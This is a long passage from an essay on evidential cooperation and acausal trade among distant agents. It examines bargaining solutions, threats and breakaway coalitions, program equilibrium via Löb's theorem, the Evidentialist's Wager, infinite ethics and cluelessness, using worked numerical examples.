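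Doubling Player 3's weight makes a vanilla cake count equally whether he or Player 1 eats it, so the weighted sum no longer determines who should get it. If his weight is slightly higher than that, he gets all the vanilla and Player 1 gets nothing. Oesterheld concedes that no weights reliably benefit all three players.

Some methods first try to put everyone's utility on a common scale. One sets each agent's best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. Oesterheld objects that this neglects an agent who cares almost entirely about something rarely attainable, because most decisions would barely change her score. He considers it more promising to give every utility function the same variance, which under certain assumptions gives everyone equal voting power.

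Treutlein shows that a compromise can leave someone worse off even when the variances are equal. In his example, both players get 0 by default. Player 1 can give up 1 unit so that Player 2 gains 3, but Player 2 can do nothing for Player 1. Because the variances are already equal, the method just adds the utilities, which favors the sacrifice. Player 1 has no reason to join this compromise, since he would only lose by it. The example is extreme because no deal could have benefited him, but it shows that a scaling method does not ensure that each participant gains.

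Treutlein therefore prefers to choose a division directly, and favours the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. Changing the units of anyone's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. In the cake game the players maximise

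(u₁ − 3) × (u₂ − 3) × (u₃ − 1).

Player 1 gets about 2.4 vanilla cakes, Player 2 gets 1.7 strawberry cakes and Player 3 gets the rest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a later alternative, makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could have gained.

| | No trade | Equal weights | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
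| Player 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Treutlein argues for Nash's solution on the grounds that distant agents might find it too. It follows from a few simple conditions. One is that removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the result. If an agent looks for plausible conditions and settles on this solution, she has some reason to think that similar agents will do the same. Treutlein describes this as an informal judgement of psychological plausibility. Economists have found both solutions and disagree about which is fairer.

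Player 3 also does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky than under Nash, so he may find its conditions more persuasive. CLR calls this kind of self-deception "superrationalizing", in which an agent believes she chose terms impartially when she chose them because they suit her. She then expects others to adopt the same terms, though they will choose whichever suit themselves. CLR describes an ideal procedure that would consider every cooperator's values, circumstances and likely mistakes, but urges humans not even to try to approximate it.

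The terms also depend on when the agents settle them. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents each get one turn operating a distant cake machine. On each turn, an agent can send herself one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes. One values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Before they know which flavour the machine makes, giving equal weight to both agents' utilities looks best. All the cake will go to whoever likes that flavour more, so each expects 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2 units of utility. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would get nothing under these terms, though she could have had one cake by sending it to herself. If they then agree to send cake to each other instead, both do better than if each kept her own. But before they knew the flavour, a policy of doing this would have been worth only 1.8 units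 to each. Oesterheld takes this as another reason for updatelessness. He doubts that the weights would shift much in practice, because nobody is likely to learn enough about the whole multiverse.

### Defaults and breakaway groups

The Nash bargaining solution measures gains from a default, which in ordinary bargaining is what happens if the talks fail. In evidential cooperation, where nobody talks, the obvious default is for everyone to pursue only their own cause, but bargaining theory also allows agents to choose a default that strengthens their position.

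Treutlein gives an example based on a prisoner's dilemma between two players, here called Alice and Bob. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. Bob also has a spiteful option, which gives him 2 and leaves Alice with −3 if she defects. If mutual defection is the default, Nash's solution has both of them cooperate. If Bob's spite is the default, Alice cooperates every time and Bob only a quarter of the time. Bob then averages 4.75 and Alice 2.5, less than the 3 she would get if both defected.

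Treutlein thinks threats should matter less in evidential cooperation than in ordinary bargaining, because nobody issues them and humans often cannot commit to carrying them out. But he does not rule them out, since agents who reason about hypothetical bargains might also reason about hypothetical threats. Treutlein's concept of dependency equilibrium also allows the outcome that follows from Bob's threat.

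Some agents may also do better by leaving others out. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal can each produce 3 units for themselves. Ann and Bea can each instead produce 2.5 units for each of the two of them, or 2 units for each of the three. Cal can provide Ann and Bea with only half a unit each by giving up his own 3. Nash's solution gives Ann and Bea 4.33 each and Cal 5.67. Ann and Bea can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have reason to break away.

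Finnveden describes a game in which cooperation between two players harms the third. If Ann presses her button, she and Cal each lose $1 and Bea gains $3. Bea's button does the same for Ann. Cal's button costs him $1 and gives Ann and Bea $1 each. Players can also transfer money to each other. If only Ann and Bea press, they gain $2 each and Cal loses $2. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total. Ann and Bea will not accept less than the combined $4 they can get without Cal, so he loses at least $1 and would prefer that nobody cooperated.

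Whether Cal should join depends on the default he compares a deal with. Any deal open to him is a loss compared with no cooperation, but if Ann and Bea would otherwise make a pact without him, joining means losing $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden thinks Cal might reason from the second default, but does not know how to build this into a general procedure. Treutlein proves that when contributions from different regions add up, there is always a division that no group would want to leave. In some games, however, every such division leaves someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He suggests a different default that would guarantee stability, but leaves open which default distant agents would use.

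Oesterheld's answer to Dennis, who wanted an exception for himself, also applies to breakaway groups. Someone who excludes partners merely because it suits her should expect others to exclude her. This answer is weaker against Ann and Bea, because they could follow the rule "leave out those who contribute too little" and be glad if everyone else did too.

### Unequal influence

The parties may also differ in how much influence they have over each other. Finnveden works out when two agents can still make a deal. Suppose the deal costs Alice l_A and brings Bob g_B, while it costs Bob l_B and brings Alice g_A. Let c_AB be the influence Alice thinks she has over Bob, and c_BA the influence he thinks he has over her. Alice gains if c_AB × g_A exceeds l_A, and Bob gains if c_BA × g_B exceeds l_B. If one of them can scale their contribution up or down, terms that suit both exist whenever

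c_AB × c_BA × (g_B / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) > 1.

For example, suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Each thinks their influence over the other is 50 percentage points. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, which is greater than 1, so a deal is possible. If Bob sends $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents.

If Alice has influence over Bob but he has none over her, the product is zero. No deal between them can work, however much good each could do for the other, because Bob expects the same from Alice whether or not he cooperates. One-way influence requires a disagreement like the earlier one, in which only Alice believed in the correlation and she switched but got nothing in return. If they share the same beliefs, the covariance of their choices is a single number, so either both have influence or neither does. Their influence can still be unequal.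 If Alice cooperates half the time and Bob a tenth of the time, the variances of their choices are 0.25 and 0.09, which makes Bob's influence over Alice nearly three times hers over him.

Large numbers can make a deal possible when influence is weak on both sides. Finnveden imagines Alice, who wants paperclips, and Bob, who wants staples. Alice can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, while Bob needs the same resources for either item. If each has an influence of 10 percentage points over the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low for a deal. But if the universe contains huge numbers of agents like each of them, and each has an influence of 20 percentage points over agents with the same goal, the main loss is what those like-minded agents give up, as in Treutlein's model. Finnveden therefore divides the product by 0.2 × 0.2, which gives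 1.5, so both sides can gain. If one side has no influence over the other, the product remains zero however large the universe is.

### Predicting a partner who is predicting you

Trade by mutual prediction could give the parties more control over the terms only if each can foresee the other's terms and refuse those it dislikes. Such predictions are circular, because to predict whether Bob will cooperate, Alice has to predict what he predicts about her, which depends on what he thinks she predicts about him, and so on. If each tries to do this by simulating the other, each simulation contains another and neither finishes.

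Computer programs that can read each other's code can escape this regress. In the simplest method, a program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies then cooperate safely, but an extra space in one makes both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) presents a method that tolerates such differences. Its program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written differently, because of Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a statement S is provable whenever one can prove that "if S is provable, then S is true". Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate, so S would be true. By the theorem,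 S is provable, and both programs cooperate.

Simulation can also work if it is sure to stop. In a 2019 paper, Oesterheld described a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If two such programs face each other and that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average. It always stops at a program that cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that choice.

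These methods all require the other program's code. Alice does not have Bob's, and can only guess which programs are running in distant regions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of just a thousand bits, or about 10³⁰¹, and describing a mind would take far more bits. She can prove that an imagined partner would cooperate with her, but the proof does not show that any such partner exists. Her cooperation also gains her nothing unless Bob has picked her out from all the agents he could imagine, and modelled her well enough that his prediction depends on what she actually decides.

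Alice can also imagine threats as easily as trades. For every agent who might reward her for promoting art, she can imagine another who would punish her for promoting it, or for not promoting it. She has no observations that favour one of these agents over the others. Treutlein thinks rational agents should not give in to coercion. If Alice predictably ignores threats, Bob gains nothing by making them. But to apply this policy, she must distinguish a threat from the withdrawal of a favour. That distinction depends on the default, and the parties have not agreed on one.

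Each party may also race to commit itself before it has modelled the other, so that the other has to adapt. According to a comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections*, this race makes little sense in evidential cooperation, where agents do not usually need to verify what their partners do. Trade based on mutual prediction involves both the race and the need to verify.

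A supporter can reply that humans need not attempt mutual simulation themselves. Treutlein thinks it is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, which might be able to survey the likely kinds of mind and model the most common ones. This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism in principle, but it also means that mutual prediction gives humans no reason to act differently now for the sake of distant agents.

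The reply does not fully protect evidential cooperation. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two mechanisms, because agents who are merely similar face much the same regress when they try to infer each other's choices from their own. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, gave this as one of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

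### Norms in place of bargains

Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that the usual stories about civilisations simulating each other leave out easier ways to reach agreement. Written arguments can refer to one another without an endless regress, as the proofs about FairBot do. Bargaining with one imagined partner at a time is also inefficient, so a civilisation could instead ask what most others would value or tolerate and follow norms that many of them could agree on. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this for a long time.

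Critch relies on a result called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone upholds a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose the agents' rules guarantee that x is true if they can prove that □x implies x. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. It follows in six steps that everyone upholds the norm:

1. As a matter of logic, x implies (□x → x).
2. Therefore □x implies □(□x → x).
3. By the agents' rules, □(□x → x) implies x.
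4. From steps 2 and 3, □x implies x.
5. Step 4 is now proved, so □(□x → x) is true.
6. By the agents' rules again, x is true.

The proof is valid whatever norm x describes. Agents with suitable rules could use it to uphold honesty or a duty to make paperclips. They must therefore settle on the same norm first, and each must have reason to think that the others' rules have the required form. Critch suggests that simple and widely useful norms are the most likely candidates, particularly those about respecting boundaries. One example is asking for consent before entering someone's home, and a larger one would be asking before sending copies of one's civilisation into another's region. Following each season's fashions is a much less likely candidate.

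Shared norms would leave an agent with fewer minds to model, because she could consider what many of them have in common. If most agents supported a norm against coercion, particular threats would also matter less. But one reader of Critch's essay doubts that the powerful would have much interest in such norms, since a being that knows it has no equal would gain little by cooperating. Norms this general also leave most terms of a trade unsettled. The suffering reducer and the art lover could both respect every boundary and still not know how much relief work or art each should give up for the other.

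## Acting on the argument while doubting it

Suppose the suffering reducer finds causal decision theory (CDT) more convincing than evidential decision theory (EDT), as most specialists do, but isn't certain of it. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), including Oesterheld and Treutlein, argue that an altruist who is unsure between the two theories should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. On their view, the suffering reducer can't leave distant agents out of her plans just because she favors CDT.

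The argument has three premises. First, well-informed people still disagree about decision theory, so nobody should be close to certain of CDT. Second, someone unsure between two theories should hedge by leaning towards the one under which more is at stake. Third, correlated agents raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, because an altruist cares what those agents achieve but cannot cause it.

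### One dose or ten

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. The agent can take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and is empty otherwise.

Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life, whatever B contains. Under EDT, taking B alone is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives. Taking B alone is therefore better by 8.8 lives.

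An agent who gives EDT a credence of only 1 per cent can weight the difference in lives under each theory by her credence in that theory. The case for taking one box then comes to 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives, and the case for taking both comes to 0.99. She should take both boxes unless something multiplies the stakes under EDT by more than 0.99/0.088 = 11.25.

Correlated agents can do that. Suppose N other agents face similar boxes and she has an acausal influence of c over each. If she takes one box, she should expect cN more of them to do the same, and each of those saves about 8.8 more lives. With a credence of e in EDT, she should take one box when

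e × 8.8 × (1 + cN) > 1 − e.

If e is 1 per cent and c is one percentage point, she needs just over 1,025 correlated agents. The table applies the same formula to other figures.

| Credence in EDT | Agents needed if influence is 1 point | Agents needed if influence is 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 228 |
| 1% | 1,025 | 102,500 |
| 0.1% | about 11,250 | about 1.1 million |
| One in a million | about 11.4 million | about 1.1 billion |

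MacAskill and colleagues consider such numbers modest. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, so the wager may not require a multiverse. It does require an altruistic agent, since a selfish one gains nothing from other people's doses.

The correlated agents in this example all want what she wants, but trade involves agents who want different things. Suppose there are M suffering reducers and ten times as many art lovers. Each art lover who switches gains her 20 units, and each suffering reducer who switches, herself included, loses her one. If she switches, each other suffering reducer is one percentage point more likely to switch, and each art lover is a tenth of a point more likely. Under EDT, switching gains her about 0.001 × 10M × 20 − 0.01M − 1 = 0.19M − 1 units, and under CDT it loses her one. At 1 per cent credence in EDT,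 she should switch if M is more than about 526.

If her influence over art lovers were a hundred times weaker, switching would be a loss under EDT too, of about 0.008M units, and both theories would favor keeping to her cause. More agents raise the stakes under EDT relative to CDT, but the wager can only strengthen the case for the option EDT already favors.

### Whether to hedge at all

MacAskill and colleagues offer several cases against the alternative view that a person should simply follow the correct decision theory, whichever it is. In one, box A holds $980,000, and box B holds $1 million if a predictor who is 99 per cent reliable expected the person to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking only box B and taking both boxes are each worth $990,000. Under CDT, taking both is better by $980,000. Even someone who is 90 per cent confident in EDT should surely take both,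 since she loses nothing under EDT. But if EDT is correct and she should simply follow it, she has no reason to prefer either option.

Another pair of cases sets a million doses of a cure against a stick of gum. In the first, taking only the opaque box means giving up the gum under CDT, while taking both means expecting to give up the million doses under EDT. Most people feel that taking one box is right. The second case reverses the stakes, with only the gum at stake under EDT and a million lives under CDT, and taking both boxes seems right. No single theory gives both answers. A study that the authors ran with others also found that people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under EDT.

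Suppose someone could pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that sets out the correct decision theory so clearly that any reader will accept it. By either theory's standards, following that theory at once is better than paying $5 and then doing the same thing. Yet with lives at stake, not reading the book would seem reckless. Paying makes sense only if her uncertainty about the theories should affect what she does.

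These cases make hedging attractive but don't show exactly how to do it. Anyone who hedges needs a second-order theory about how much weight to give each decision theory, and can be unsure about that theory too. She might, for example, give some credence to the view that one should just follow whichever decision theory one finds most probable. Hedging between that view and hedging requires a third-order theory, and so on without end. It is also unclear in what sense one ought to hedge. In ethics, people sometimes say that a person morally ought to follow the true moral theory but rationally ought to hedge. That distinction is harder to draw here because decision theories are already theories of what is rational. The authors leave open whether one should hedge, and defend their conclusion only on the assumption that one should.

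### Comparing stakes across theories

The calculation compares the lives at stake under one theory with the lives at stake under another, so it needs a common scale. Moral theories often lack one. For example, someone who could kill one person to save five might be torn between a theory that requires maximising good outcomes and one that forbids killing. She has no obvious unit for comparing how much is at stake under each.

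The problem looks easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT both take an agent's values as given and differ only over which probabilities to combine with them, so a life saved should count equally in both calculations. Some philosophers instead derive an agent's values from her preferences. To accommodate this view, MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that covers both theories, and match the values where the two theories agree.

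A critic can reply that this choice of scale decides the result in advance. Suppose someone is unsure whether to care about total or average welfare, and scales the two views so that they have equal stakes in a world with one person. In a world with n people, giving each person one more unit of welfare then counts n times as much on the total view as on the average view, so the total view wins almost every time. Similarly, giving EDT and CDT equal stakes in a world without correlated agents lets EDT win whenever there are many correlated agents.

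"The Evidentialist's Wager" answers that its scale sometimes gives CDT the higher stakes. In its example, an agent can send $10,000 to a good charity from one box and perhaps another $20,000 from a second, under the usual Newcomb rules. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and donates to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000. Under EDT, taking only the second is better by $9,600 without the twin, but by only $4,800 once his donations are included.

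The example shows that EDT doesn't win by definition, but it is less reassuring to the critic, because the authors expect such cases to be rare in a world with many correlated agents. A better defence is that any other scale would make a saved life count for less under EDT merely because other agents are saving lives too. That is hard to justify to someone who cares equally about every life.

### Good Twins and Evil Twins

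Correlated agents who share an agent's values have been called her "Good Twins", and those with opposite values her "Evil Twins". If she has as many Good Twins as Evil Twins, and equal influence over both, their effects cancel out. Her decision to take one box is evidence that a great many doses will save lives, but it is equally evidence that her Evil Twins will be able to do as much harm. The stakes under EDT then fall back to 8.8 lives, and someone with 1 per cent credence in EDT should take both boxes.

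MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance among so many agents would be a striking coincidence. They add that if Evil Twins were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, but the stakes would still be enormous. But under EDT, the stakes depend on what the agent believes about the balance, not on the actual balance. Suppose she is sure that one group outnumbers the other by a billion, but thinks each is equally likely to be the larger. The two possibilities cancel in expectation, so she has no more at stake than if she knew the numbers were equal.

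She could try to find out whether agents who share her values outnumber her Evil Twins. But if her Evil Twins do the same research, they will get the opposite answer, because the agents who share her values are the ones who oppose theirs. The two groups would then have different evidence, and their decisions might no longer correlate. In that case, each agent's decision would correlate mainly with those of agents who share her values, and she would take one box for their sake.

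A simpler answer is that she shouldn't think the two kinds are equally common. She knows that at least one agent, herself, combines her way of deciding with her values. Evolution probably leads most creatures to prefer happiness to suffering, even if it doesn't affect whether they prefer red walls or green ones. Ways of making decisions are also probably correlated with values, so an agent who reasons as she does is more likely than average to share her values.

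Even a slight majority of Good Twins would be enough. If they made up 51 per cent of her twins, she would need 51,250 correlated agents instead of 1,025, which is still a tiny number in a large universe. But if they made up 49 per cent, a similar number of agents would make EDT recommend taking both boxes. A difference of two percentage points can therefore reverse the recommendation, and nobody can survey the population, so the wager is only as reliable as the reasons for expecting Good Twins to be more common.

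The last of those reasons, that reasoning and values go together, also weakens the case for trade. The suffering reducer needs partners who reason as she does but want something else, and DiGiovanni doubts that there are enough of them mainly because of this link. She could still have enough partners and few Evil Twins if most of her correlated agents agreed that suffering is bad but many of them cared more about art. If a partner's help is worth 20 times her sacrifice and she has equal influence over everyone, she needs only one such art lover for every 20 suffering reducers. But the more closely values follow reasoning, the safer the wager is from Evil Twins and the less it supports trade. If art lovers were rarer than one in 21 of her correlated agents, the high stakes under EDT would count against switching.

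### Whether the wager is fanatical

For someone whose credence in EDT is one in a million, the wager closely resembles a Pascal's mugging. But at a credence of 10 per cent, the wager works with three agents and an influence of one percentage point, and acting on it would not be fanatical.

Some philosophers would defend even the extreme version. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that refusing to trade a modest certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one also has severe drawbacks. People who refuse must turn down trade-offs that seem attractive. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability have absurdly large effects. And their rankings will depend on remote events that their choice does not affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

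The last of these drawbacks is awkward for supporters of the wager to raise, because the wager also makes decisions depend on remote agents whom nobody can affect. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising for beliefs about distant future agents to matter to a choice between two boxes. An evidentialist can reply that her choice is at least evidence about those agents, but not about ancient Egypt, though a causalist won't see much difference between the two cases.

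### Wagering on the other premises

The same reasoning applies to other parts of the case for ECL. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlines three wagers for letting ECL guide action, including one for acting as if the universe is large. What an agent infers about the agents correlated with her matters much more if the universe is large, because a small universe contains few of them.

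In the problem with the cure, doubts about size and about decision theory multiply. An agent who gives EDT a 1 per cent chance of being right, and also sees only a 1 per cent chance that her correlated agents exist, needs 102,500 of them instead of the 1,025 she would need if she were sure they existed. A hypothesis that is a hundred times less likely therefore carries the same weight if it has a hundred times as many agents.

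A wager is less one-sided if it relies on correlation with agents who have other values. A larger universe increases the possible gains, but it increases the losses from other suffering reducers switching just as fast.

For people who care about average welfare, small worlds may dominate decisions instead. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* argues that their choices can depend overwhelmingly on the tiny chance that solipsism is true, so that the agent is the only being with any welfare. Giving one person a unit of welfare raises the average by one 100-billionth of a unit in a world of 100 billion people, but by a full unit in a world containing only the agent. If she gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, a unit for herself is therefore worth about as much as 101 units for other people.

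EDT weakens this pull without reversing it. If a fixed fraction of the population correlates with an averagist who follows EDT, the good they do grows in proportion to the population, so its effect on the average is the same however large the world is. She can therefore take distant agents seriously, but she has no special reason to act as if there are very many of them.

### Risk aversion

Wagering on EDT may seem wrong to someone who dislikes long shots. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that in moral decisions, a follower of EDT in a large universe can't in practice be averse to risk. Wilkinson begins with a choice between rescuing one person for certain and spinning a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, one of which leads to the rescue of 38 people. The wheel rescues slightly more people on average, 38/37 or about 1.03. But a cautious agent who values the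 rescue of n people at √n would prefer the certain rescue, which is worth 1, to the spin, which is worth (√38)/37, or about 0.17.

Under EDT, her choice is evidence that many similar agents will choose the same way. If 1,000 of them each spin a separate wheel, good and bad luck mostly even out. A thousand certain rescues are worth √1,000, or about 31.6, while a thousand spins are worth about 31.9 on average. So the cautious agent should now spin, as someone indifferent to risk would.

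Someone cautious enough to turn down one spin may also turn down any finite number of spins. This is true of her if she values n rescues at 1 − a⁻ⁿ, where a is greater than 1. But Wilkinson shows that with infinitely many correlated agents, the spins are certain to produce the better outcome, so every attitude to risk favours them. (If a winning spin rescued 37 people instead of 38, the two options would have equal averages and neither would stay ahead permanently.) Even a modest chance of infinitely many agents is enough to favour the spins, unless she would refuse a fair chance of an infinite gain to avoid a finite loss. Some theories of risk allow that refusal, but Wilkinson considers their implications bizarre.

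The argument also requires the outcomes of the agents' choices to become independent as the agents get farther apart. This is true of roulette spins but not of every risk. If nobody knows whether insects can suffer, the agents who spend resources on protecting them will all succeed or all fail, so having more agents doesn't average out the risk.

The same is true of the suffering reducer's doubts about EDT and about correlation across different values, so she can accept Wilkinson's result and still be cautious about giving up relief work. Wilkinson also points out that the argument gives anyone who finds it absurd to ignore risk a new reason to reject EDT.

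### Infinite worlds

If space is infinite and matter takes on every possible arrangement infinitely often, infinitely many copies of the agent face the two boxes. They save infinitely many lives whether they each take one box or both. In standard arithmetic the two totals are equal, so EDT gives no reason to prefer either choice. Causalists have the same problem, because adding one life to an infinite total doesn't increase it.

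MacAskill and colleagues restore the comparison with a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Under this principle, one world is better than another if it contains more value in every region around the agent's location beyond a certain size. They follow Frank Arntzenius in comparing acts by the expected value in each region. Wilkinson relies on a similar principle, which requires the advantage to hold whatever location the regions are drawn around.

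On this method, the stakes under CDT stay at one life however large the region is, while the stakes under EDT grow without limit, as long as each large region contains more correlated than anti-correlated agents. So for any credence in EDT above zero, the method favors taking one box once the region is large enough. The exact exchange rate between value under the two theories no longer matters either, as long as it is finite. But someone who was uneasy about wagering on a one-in-a-million chance will be more uneasy here, because a chance of one in a trillion trillion would lead to the same choice.

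The method also makes the value of a world depend on where people are. Suppose an infinite row of agents in which two who choose as she does are always followed by one who does the opposite. If she takes one box, each group of three saves 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 lives, and if she takes both, it saves 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. The agents, along with the people they save, can be rearranged so that each group has one who chooses as she does and two who do the opposite. This leaves nobody out, because there are infinitely many of each kind. Taking one box now saves 12 lives per group and taking both saves 21, so the method favors taking both, even though everyone's welfare is the same as before.

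This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. Giving up the regions doesn't solve the problem, because the philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that the Pareto principle, combined with other plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds impossible to rank against each other. The available methods therefore give different answers to the problem of the two boxes.

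| Method | Credence in EDT needed to favour one box |
|---|---|
| Standard arithmetic of infinite totals | None is enough, since the totals are equal |
| Expected value in ever larger regions | Any above zero |
| Hyperreal numbers, which distinguish sizes of infinity | Depends on the details, but can be extremely small |
| Discounting value by distance | Depends on how steep the discount is |
| Pareto with Askell's other assumptions | Often no ranking at all |

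Discounting shows most clearly how much the choice matters. Suppose the discounted number of correlated agents comes to 100, and the agent's influence over each is one percentage point. These correlated agents only double the stakes under EDT, so someone with 1 per cent credence in EDT should take both boxes. If a gentler discount brings the number to 2,000, she should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues don't regard discounting as a leading contender, and few altruists would accept that a life matters less because it is far away. They conclude that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

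Critics think this lets the choice of method decide the answer. Wanting to compare infinite worlds is a reason to hope for a method, but it is little evidence that any particular method is correct. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that infinities ruin the prospects of a simple utilitarianism, and that at some points existing theories break down altogether instead of just giving strange results. A supporter of the wager can answer that anyone who cares about total welfare in an infinite universe needs some method of comparison to justify even an ordinary act of kindness. That is true, but the Pareto principle alone supports ordinary kindness, because it makes someone better off and can leave everyone else as they were. The wager needs a method that also weighs gains in some regions against losses in others.

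The return on trade also depends on how the inhabitants of an infinite universe are arranged. Such a universe has infinitely many suffering reducers and art lovers, and the same inhabitants could be arranged so that every large region held ten art lovers for each suffering reducer, or ten suffering reducers for each art lover. If each art lover's help is worth 20 units to a suffering reducer, and she has a hundredth as much influence over art lovers as over her own kind, trading returns two units for each one given up in the first arrangement and a fiftieth of a unit in the second.

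## Unpredictable consequences and what could be done in practice

So far the suffering reducer has judged her choice by what she can infer from it about other suffering reducers and about art lovers. A universe large enough to contain both would also contain agents she has never imagined, and her choice may be evidence about some of them too. If her switching makes it slightly more likely that a million unknown civilisations will do something terrible, the art lovers' help may not make up for it.

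### Two kinds of cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness in 2016. Suppose someone helps a stranger across a road. The traffic waits a few seconds, some couples conceive at slightly different moments, and different people exist for the rest of history. One of them might become a tyrant, but a tyrant might just as easily have been born if the stranger had crossed alone. This is simple cluelessness, and it gives little cause for worry because, Greaves holds, we can treat such possibilities as equally likely, so they cancel out.

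Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Paying for mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the future population. There are arguments that this would help later generations, and quite different arguments that it would harm them. Because the arguments aren't symmetrical, it would be arbitrary to assume they cancel out.

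The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that events in the remote future depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose, so an act's effects may fade with time. We can't expect the same of acausal influence, because it depends on how similar two agents are and doesn't weaken with distance.

Only some of the suffering reducer's ignorance is of the simple kind. If she gives up relief work because of an abstract argument, that may be evidence that powerful civilisations treat weaker ones generously. It may also be evidence that other agents commit atrocities because of abstract arguments. She has some reason to expect each but no method for comparing them.

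### Whether everyone has the same problem

Nguyen and Aldred consider two objections to ECL along these lines. The first is that unknown acausal effects could be large enough to turn an apparently good act into a bad one. They reply that ignoring ECL does not remove this danger. If the world is large and acausal influence is real, doing relief work or campaigning for farm animals is also evidence about unknown agents. They conclude that cluelessness is a valid concern, but not a much greater one for ECL than for other causes.

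This is a good answer to anyone who assumes relief work is the safe default, but it does less to support switching. If the suffering reducer cannot compare the total consequences of her two options, she loses her reason to switch as well as her impartial reason to stay. She must then rely on other considerations, most of which favour relief work. People near her are in pain, she may have made promises to them, and she can see whether her help is working. Switching has no comparable support, because everything she hopes to gain from it would happen among agents she will never observe.

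In the second objection, the suffering reducer bets on the world in which she is not clueless. If the universe is small or acausal influence is unreal, relief work is clearly better. If the universe is large and the influence is real, she has no idea what to do, so she might as well act as though the first possibility were true. Nguyen and Aldred accept that this objection applies to ECL in particular, but the bet makes them uncomfortable, and they answer that always assuming a world in which one isn't clueless would lead to many more uncomfortable bets.

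Discomfort with the bet is a weak objection from supporters of a theory that often relies on wagers. A better objection is that the bet wrongly assumes the possibility of cluelessness contributes nothing to the expected difference between the options. Suppose she gives two possibilities an even chance. In the first, relief work is better by 1 unit. In the second, she is clueless, and the difference could reasonably be anything from 1,000 units in favour of relief work to 1,000 against. The expected difference then lies between 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −499.5 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5, so she is still clueless about which option is better.

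Even if she thinks acausal effects have only a 1 per cent chance of being real, the range is about −9 to 11. A causalist who hedges between decision theories by comparing their stakes therefore has the problem too. A causalist who simply follows CDT avoids it, although she may still be clueless about her effects on Earth's distant future.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni has since developed a broader argument that covers every attempt to do good impartially, with or without acausal influence. It starts from unawareness, which differs from ordinary uncertainty. A gambler doesn't know how a die will land but can list the six outcomes, whereas someone trying to improve the whole future has never thought of many of the possible outcomes. Those she has thought of, such as "humanity settles other galaxies", are too vague to value precisely.

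In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we cannot say which of two strategies is better on impartial grounds. His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on these grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason, and neither a precise estimate nor a "best guess" can supply one. Third, our understanding of the consequences across the cosmos is that coarse. He doesn't infer that nothing matters, since honesty and compassion, for example, can still guide us.

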